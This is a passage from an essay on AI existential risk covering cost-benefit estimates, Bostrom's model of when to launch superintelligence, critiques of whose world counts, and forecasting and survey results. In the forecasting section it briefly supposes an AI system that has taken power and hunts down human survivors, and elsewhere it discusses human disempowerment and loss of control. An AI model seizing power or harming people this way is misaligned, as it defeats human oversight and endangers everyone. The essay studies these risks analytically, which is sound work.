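2. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
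4. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The measures therefore pass the test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are not counted. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

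The weakest input is the estimate that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to picture many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They describe this as an illustration and not a full defence. On their cautious assumptions, the measures must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even.

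The result for the whole set also isn't much evidence about AI in particular. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes towards preventing pandemics. But at the same value per life, $10 billion is worth spending on AI even if it has only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

Their estimate of the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people includes Ord's figure of 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. But Ord's definition includes permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody. If half of his 10 per cent consisted of outcomes without deaths, the risk of mass death from AI would be 5 per cent. A value per statistical life cannot measure the loss from such outcomes.

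Shulman and Thornley also think that counting all possible future people would justify spending too much. By Bostrom's estimate, even the 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives. At $7 million per life, that is $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A government that accepted this figure might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much safety with public support. They would still have governments fund refuges that mainly benefit later generations, as long as present citizens are willing to pay.

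### When present people gain from speed

In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the cost of safety is money. If greater safety also means waiting for AI, some people who might have benefited from it will die during the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines this trade-off only for people alive today. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die of something else.

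Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence that cured ageing and disease might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's today, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If it extended the average only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it neither extended nor improved anyone's life, no risk would be acceptable.

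Besides launching now or never, Bostrom considers waiting until AI is safer. He assumes that safety improves at a yearly rate and that 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But four fifths of the people who die during that year would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2 per cent of the population would lose their chance of a long life. With these figures, the best wait is only about eight months.

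Other assumptions lengthen or shorten the wait. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait if the initial risk is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
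| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the first row, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, whether it started at 20 or 50. This figure is high partly because Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time when most of them will come later, as people age. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, so the model overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With 0.8 per cent in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes about 11 years instead of eight months, or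 slightly less if the death rate rises in the meantime.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could become permanent or drive development into secret or military programmes.

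Existing people don't all have the same interest in an early launch. If a ten-year delay lowered the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 7 per cent, a healthy child's chance of reaching the new era would rise from 80 to about 93 per cent, because she is almost certain to live through the delay. A patient with a 50 per cent chance of dying each year would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of living through it. Bostrom argues that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would further shorten the optimal delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

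### Objections to the case for speed

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Under Bostrom's model, he would be more willing than a young person to gamble, but only if he shared its assumptions about what superintelligence would do for him.

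In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it to support going faster. Someone, apparently Bostrom, denied that counting only existing people was the correct moral view, and defended the calculation as a study of one element that a more complete view might include. The paper says that it does not support any particular policy.

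Another problem is that average life expectancy is the same whether there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. In a footnote, Bostrom lets readers interpret the probability of doom as the expected fraction of the population that dies. Someone could then use the simplest version of the model to defend a plan that knowingly killed 7.76 billion people so that the remaining 240 million could live for 1,400 years. Few people who care about those alive today would accept this. Part of the objection is about fairness and consent, which a sum of years does not include.

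### Growth and longer lives

Bostrom's conclusion depends more on longer lives than on wealth, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones explains why in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year people use it. Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so a 1 per cent risk of losing it costs them about 6 per cent of consumption. The 10 per cent gain is larger, so they should use the AI. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and they should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

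As people grow richer, they value their lives more and extra consumption less. How long they should keep using the AI depends on how quickly this happens. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. They should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that well-being has a ceiling, they might stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

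In Jones's second model, the only extinction risk comes at the moment AI is adopted. Afterwards, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and a γ close to 1 gives almost logarithmic utility.

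| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent when γ is 2, because a person can enjoy only so much. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce people's chance of dying, so someone can trade one directly against the other.

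Jones's model counts future births as well as people alive today, and gives less weight to later years. Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk if AI does not lengthen lives. When AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too.

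That result depends on a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He adds that his models treat the death of a tenth of the population like a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and that many people would want to be more careful about extinction. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. In 2025 he corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

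If AI can be delayed, counting future generations favours caution again. Suppose humanity could last a million years and a delay of 100 years would make AI safer. The delay would use up 0.01 per cent of that future, so on the total view it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom made a similar argument for long delays in 2003, counting all future people. The same delay would be far worse for people alive today, because nearly all of them would die before it ended.

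## Groups within humanity: unequal exposure and who sets the definition

The total number of lives saved does not depend on whose lives they are. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of human extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, but raises the chance that a particular people of one million dies out from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. In a world of 8 billion, the policy would save an expected 8 million lives and lose an expected 490,000, so a planner who treats humanity as a single beneficiary will adopt it. For each member of that people, the risk of dying from either cause rises from about 2 per cent to about 51 per cent.

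The planner's arithmetic is correct, but critics object to treating humanity as one party when some people face far more danger than others and have far less say. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, notes that existential and global catastrophic risks tend to amplify social and economic inequalities. In outcome C, about 80 million people survive and the species recovers, whoever the survivors are. If they are a random 1 per cent of every people, a people of 10,000 is left with about 100 members and may not last. If they are mostly the owners of well-stocked shelters, many poorer peoples may disappear.

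### Worlds that have already ended

In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), which is about climate change rather than AI, the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte objects to stories that place catastrophe only in the future. Drawing on Candis Callison's work on Arctic peoples, he argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured what many others dread most, including ecosystem collapse, economic crash, drastic relocation and cultural disintegration. In the nineteenth century, Potawatomi people were removed from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate was different, and lost many of their ancient relationships with local species. Whyte cites the organiser Lee Sprague, who says Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have understood as a dystopian future.

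In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask of writing on human extinction and global catastrophic risk, "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" *The End of the World, for Whom?*, by someone who works in the climate justice movement, describes a family and colleagues who grew up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds", and says that fear of a coming apocalypse mostly reminds such people how forgotten they are. Political theorists disagree about whether to abandon apocalyptic language. *Apocalypse from below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among those who think it leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but reports that others have defended it over the past decade.

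In these accounts, people can live through the end of their world, so it is closer to disempowerment than to extinction. Whyte describes the Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, as having "dramatically curtailed collective agency". American settlers claimed their land, made laws and tried to end their seasonal system of government. Colonised peoples are a closer comparison for disempowered humans than the chimpanzees Carlsmith used, because they remembered governing themselves and understood what they had lost.

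The history of the Anishinaabe peoples also shows how hard it is to judge whether a loss is permanent. An observer in 1850 might have called their loss final, but they still have their own governing bodies, with much less power than their ancestors had.

### Genocide and the word "existential"

*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes an example of a "local terminal risk" from Bostrom's 2002 paper, a genocide that annihilates a people, which he noted had happened to several Indian nations. He reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, so genocide and the enslavement of millions fall outside it by definition. Bostrom granted that such events are tragic for the people affected, but wrote that for humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

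The chapter calls this callous and considers the threshold too high to be useful, because no event in recorded history meets it. The objection to the threshold is weak, since people can have good reason to prepare for something that has never happened. The chapter also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition, because its perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth, which constrains what humanity can become. But Bostrom required a *drastic* loss of potential, and someone could accept that every genocide destroys something irreplaceable while denying that each one destroys most of what humanity could achieve.

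Another criticism is that existential risk researchers neglect what others have learned about genocide. Bostrom complained in 2013 that the Scopus database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. *Calamity Theory* repeats the search as of March 2020 and adds another term.

| Search term | Papers in Scopus, March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100 |
| Dung beetles | 2,103 |
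| Genocide | 7,166 |

The chapter concludes that Bostrom overlooked a huge body of relevant work, including Indigenous responses to genocide. Search counts show that this work exists, but only a citation study could show how far the field ignores it. The counts also vary greatly between databases. In JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences, "human extinction" returned 66,809 results and "genocide" 43,926, perhaps because the search also matched documents that use "human" and "extinction" separately.

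If the charge is right, the field lacks evidence it needs. Genocide is the best-documented case of people organising to destroy an entire group, and some AI catastrophes would involve people using AI for that purpose. Research on how victims survived and rebuilt could also improve guesses about recovery, and whether a disaster counts as existential often depends on those guesses.

### Whether outcome E is existential

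In outcome E, AI causes one people to perish while the rest of the world continues. This is not an existential catastrophe by any definition that refers to the whole species, and it may not be a global catastrophe either. If 5,000 peoples of 10,000 members each perished, 50 million people would die. That is about 0.6 per cent of humanity, which would not meet a threshold for global catastrophe of 10 per cent of the world's population.

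The answer changes if the beneficiary is the people itself rather than humanity. If the people's name replaces "humanity" in Ord's definition, outcome E destroys all of that people's potential. Greaves's formula can be adapted in the same way by measuring the loss against the value of the people's own future. The loss in E then exceeds her threshold, whether that threshold is 50 or 90 per cent.

Some arguments for treating human extinction as worse than the deaths it involves also apply to the end of a single people. Frick's comparison of humanity with a great painting suits a people too, since its language, law and stories seem just as irreplaceable. If Scheffler's infertility scenario affected only one people, its members might lose much of their reason to teach their songs or settle their land disputes, even though the rest of humanity had a long future. Anyone who accepts these arguments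 for the species needs a reason to reject them for a people.

One possible reason is that outsiders could learn a lost people's language from recordings and continue some of its traditions, while nobody could after human extinction. This makes E a less complete loss than extinction, but still a loss beyond the individual deaths. But on the total view, only welfare matters, so growth in other populations could fully make up for the loss.

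A definition of existential catastrophe that counts the end of any group is too broad. Over several generations, the members of a people may marry outsiders and stop using their language, freely and without regret. The group then disappears, although nobody has died early or suffered. It would be absurd to class this with genocide, so the definition must require that the group ends through killing or coercion. It must also distinguish a people from a club or a ruling caste.

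If the unqualified term also covered E, estimates would be harder to interpret, since a 10 per cent existential risk could mean a threat to everyone or to a few thousand people. It would be clearer to say "existential for" a named people and estimate that risk separately. In the policy example, a second line in the assessment would show the rise from 1 to 50 per cent, which the total of lives saved does not show.

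### Whose values the definition carries

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their own field. They used the term *techno-utopian approach* for the beliefs behind Bostrom's definitions and similar later ones. Besides the goal of technological maturity, the approach includes the beliefs that posthuman lives could be especially valuable and that people today have an overwhelming duty to make such a future possible.

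Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and technology billionaires provide much of the funding. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they object to relying on one such view when moral theories conflict and everyone has to live with the results.

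Leaving the value of the future undefined doesn't solve this problem. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then decide what its potential is, in a patient discussion he calls the "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply in the later book version of *Democratising Risk* (2024) that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They use AI as an example. Ord considers it the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but they say he recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping development. That choice makes more sense to someone who thinks permanent technological stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

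Cremer and Kemp would confine the scientific study of risk to global catastrophes and the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, and study separately whether extinction is bad and which societies are good. A practical advantage of focusing on existing humans is that researchers can ask them what they want. Cremer and Kemp propose surveys, citizens' assemblies and a more varied group of researchers, and they want ordinary citizens to approve policies that affect their risk. They cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which recommended changes across many sectors of the economy. It is less clear whether assemblies would judge AI equally well, because climate scientists can give them much firmer forecasts than AI researchers can.

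### Replies from within the field

Cremer described the paper's reception in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that finances much of the research on existential risk. She reported that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending funders. William MacAskill replied that he would gladly fund critical work, and another commenter wrote that whoever had warned about funders had not spoken for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Even if these assurances were sincere, they may not have removed the fear. One participant stayed anonymous because open disagreement might have ruined any chance of a job or grant.

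One commenter, Rubi, objected that the paper tried to cover too much and asserted points without arguing for them. Rubi also said it didn't answer the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list open questions, and that nobody expected the field's main texts to answer every counterargument. Another commenter responded to the paper's suggestion that a long future without industry need not be abhorrent by pointing out that nearly half of all children in such a society would die.

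Rubi's point about future generations is serious, because only living people can vote and they may favour themselves. Democracy can also fail small groups who are alive today. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject risks that could kill a large part of the electorate, but a people of one million is only one 8,000th of the world's electorate. If organisers chose an assembly of 1,000 people at random from the world, the chance that it included anyone from this group would be about 12 per cent. A fair assembly could therefore approve the policy that gives them a 50 per cent chance of destruction. Protecting them would require a right that the majority cannot override, or a rule that the people in danger must consent.

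### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

AI already harms some people, for example through biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. Critics say warnings of extinction draw attention away from these harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that focusing on speculative dangers serves technology companies' interests.

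Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

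Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If existential headlines distract people from immediate harms, reading them should lower the ratings for those harms. The table gives the estimated effects of reading these headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests.

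| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
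| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm and, in Study 1, of immediate harm too. Only Study 2 suggested that they distracted people from immediate harms, whose perceived impact fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual significance level of 0.05. Study 3, which was larger, found no such fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely in that sample.

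Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. This is a fair reading, because the experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. They did not test the effect of years of news coverage, or ask whether the people AI harms most feel ignored.

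The results are also weak evidence about funding or legislation. A participant can rate two dangers at 9 out of 10, but a foundation that spends $9 million of a $10 million budget on one has only $1 million left for the other. Parliamentary time is also limited. Officials could also shift their attention even if the public does not. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI was being discussed in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

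Large grants for AI safety don't prove distraction either. Cremer and Kemp calculated in December 2021 that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. These grants deprived people harmed now only if the money would otherwise have gone to them, and a donor worried about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead. A better test would be to track grants and bills over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank, or grew more slowly, where interest in extinction rose.

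Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the threat to their own lives. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more when the messages mentioned jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations, and people who respond to a message may not join a campaign. But if the researchers are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has reason to talk about present harms.

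### The outcome that spares no group

Human extinction would kill the descendants of both colonisers and the people they colonised. A people that has already survived the end of one world would lose whatever it had managed to keep. Whyte's essay gives a reason to care about this loss. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and Whyte describes people deciding what to do by imagining what past and future generations would advise. Extinction would leave them without descendants to consult or provide for.

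Cremer and Kemp also suggest that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, whatever they think of the rest of the techno-utopian approach. This makes preventing extinction a better basis for cooperation between unequal groups than preventing the loss of "potential", which some critics regard as a Western ideal. The argument does not extend to every existential catastrophe, because a permanent dictatorship spares the dictators, and the owners of the most powerful AI systems might live well in a world where everyone else had lost control.

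Even when everyone would benefit from preventing extinction, the efforts to prevent it can harm a few groups. *Calamity Theory* observes that the machines meant to save humanity will need minerals, which companies have taken largely from Black and Brown communities. Cremer and Kemp worry that autocrats could exploit proposals like Bostrom's idea of tracking everyone with wearable cameras and microphones to stop anyone from building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. People whom a government already persecutes would have the most to fear from this surveillance.

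Groups also benefit unequally from preventing extinction. Suppose a programme removes a 2 per cent risk of extinction in the 2040s. A people sure to survive until then gains 2 percentage points in its chance of survival, but a people with a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed in the 2030s gains only 1, because it may already be gone. Removing the earlier danger would double the second people's gain from preventing extinction.

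## How survey wording and death counts change the estimated risk

Forecasters need a question with a definite answer, and "Has humanity lost its potential?" doesn't have one. Most numerical research on catastrophes therefore counts deaths, which are easier to agree on, and researchers have to decide how many deaths make an event a catastrophe.

### Death tolls as thresholds

In the introduction to their 2008 volume, Bostrom and Ćirković counted a disaster as a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or caused $10 trillion of damage, but not if it killed 10,000 people or caused $10 billion of damage, as a major earthquake might. They left the cases in between undecided and saw no need yet for a precise limit. The Covid-19 pandemic exceeds their upper death threshold, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

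Many later researchers have instead used a share of the population, usually 10 per cent. That is now 800 million people, or 80 times Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure. By common estimates, the Second World War and the 1918 influenza each killed roughly 3 per cent of the people then alive, so neither would qualify. The threshold therefore includes only disasters without a modern precedent, and the number of deaths required rises with the population. But the exact cutoff is arbitrary, since a disaster that killed 9 per cent would be almost as bad.

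The deaths usually have to fall within a set period, often five years. Without a time limit, a hazard that killed 8 million people a year, roughly the toll of tobacco, would count as a global catastrophe after a century. The limit also excludes some sudden events that kill people slowly. If AI wrecked the world's economy and 1 per cent of people died of poverty each year for 30 years, far more than a tenth of humanity would die, but no five-year period would reach the threshold.

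Some forecasters count any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. A limit of zero would count a few scattered, doomed survivors as human survival, and it would be hard to check. The number 5,000 is arbitrary too, because a group's prospects depend on who survives and where. Six thousand men with no women would count as survival. Humanity would count as extinct if only 1,000 breeding pairs remained, though that many may have lived through the Toba eruption and become the ancestors of everyone alive today.

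Researchers who want to detect smaller or nearer dangers choose lower death thresholds. In a study described by Longterm Wiki, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert thought that certain advances in AI would raise this risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. With a threshold of 800 million deaths, the study would have covered only a small part of that risk.

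The expert panel in a June 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used an even broader definition. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that Shulman and Thornley took from the US government, a million deaths amount to a loss of $7 trillion, 70 times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage in 2005 to meet the financial threshold.

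| Threshold | Share of today's population killed |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 deaths | 0.001% |
| More than 1 million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy | 0.01%, or none |
| 10 million deaths or a cost of $10 trillion | 0.1%, or none |
| More than a tenth of humanity within five years | 10% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 99.9999% |

Outcome C, in which 80 million people survive, meets every threshold in the table except the last. Outcome D, in which people lose control of their future but nobody dies, meets none of the thresholds based only on deaths. Laws and company rules on AI set their own thresholds, some far lower.

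### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both the 10 per cent and the 5,000-person thresholds in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

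The organisers couldn't reward participants for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded them for predicting other people's forecasts. This encouraged participants to understand people who disagreed with them, but it couldn't establish whose forecasts were right.

The table gives median forecasts to 2100. A catastrophe kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people. "Specialists" are experts on the hazard in question. The last column is the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median.

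| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | Specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Specialists | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters ranked the dangers differently depending on the death toll. They considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A government that trusted these forecasts would give priority to nuclear war if it defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, and to AI if it counted only extinction.

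Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so dividing the estimated risk of extinction by the estimated risk of catastrophe gives roughly the chance that a catastrophe would kill almost everyone. For superforecasters, this is about one in six for AI, one in 50 for nuclear war and one in 80 for engineered pathogens. The most likely explanation is that people imagine an AI catastrophe continuing to threaten survivors. A war or an epidemic can end with many people still alive because no one is trying to find them, but an AI system that had taken power and was trying to eliminate humans could keep looking for survivors or use up what they needed to live. Someone who thinks of AI only as a cause of accidents would expect a much lower ratio.

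Among specialists on engineered pathogens, the ratio was even higher than the one for AI. They may have been thinking of an attacker who designs a disease to kill everyone, which would make the pathogen more like a hostile AI than like influenza. The ratios are only approximate, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give any individual's view, and a different group of specialists assessed each hazard.

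Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that experts and superforecasters did not converge in most risk categories after hearing each other's arguments, although the organisers had hoped they would. Their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of about eight. Reports that quote only one group leave out this disagreement. For example, IDM wrote that the tournament put the risk near 3 per cent, which is the specialists' median.

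### What the institute found afterwards

The institute later asked people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it to find the sources of their disagreement. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a median of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected that settling one of the most important questions that could be answered soon would narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

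The groups were much closer when the institute asked a broader question, whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group said 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. The concerned group's estimate was only a third higher than the sceptics', compared with 167 times as high on the narrower question. The sceptics evidently did not think that AI was safe in the long run. The institute added 900 years and extra outcomes at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each change raised the sceptics' estimate.

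In spring 2026 the institute used the 10 per cent threshold again in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes separate questions about catastrophes of that size from any source and those directly caused by AI. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives the medians for catastrophes caused by AI.

| By the end of | AI experts | Superforecasters |
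|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is close to the 2.13 per cent from 2022, while the experts' is less than half the earlier 12 per cent. The panel had different members, so the drop doesn't show that any experts changed their minds. When the institute asked both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their probabilities roughly doubled.

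A respondent's estimate can depend on how they read the word "directly". One participant thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would probably involve human decisions, even if AI contributed. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI that kills a tenth of humanity by itself, and another 3 per cent to terrorists who do so with a virus that AI helped them design. That person could answer 1 per cent, or 4 per cent if they think "directly" covers the terrorist attack.

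The same person could consistently give the experts' 0.3 per cent for 2030 and agree with the MIT study, whose 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by the same year. The death toll in the institute's question is 800 times the one in MIT's definition, and a large enough wave of fraud could meet MIT's definition without killing anyone.

A summary can misstate the answer to even a precise question. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment on its *Introducing LEAP* records that, after criticism, the institute corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario best matched the state of AI. Someone could be certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would say so and still think the scenario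 impossible.

### Four questions in the AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its results are the usual source for claims about what "AI researchers" believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which randomly assigned its 2,778 participants one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

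| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

In a fourth question, respondents estimated the probability that human-level machines would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as an example. The median was again 5 per cent. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

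The figures for loss of control should not be higher, since any catastrophe that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also one that AI advances cause. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. The 2022 survey had shown the same pattern, with medians of 5 per cent for AI advances in general and 10 per cent for loss of control. Naming a mechanism probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine and so raises the estimate. If so, the difference between the two medians is partly an effect of the wording.

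The first three questions all ask about extinction and disempowerment together, but people who quote the answers often treat them as estimates of extinction alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes the mean of 14.4 per cent as an "extinction risk". A respondent could have answered 14 per cent by giving extinction a 2 per cent chance and disempowerment 12 per cent.

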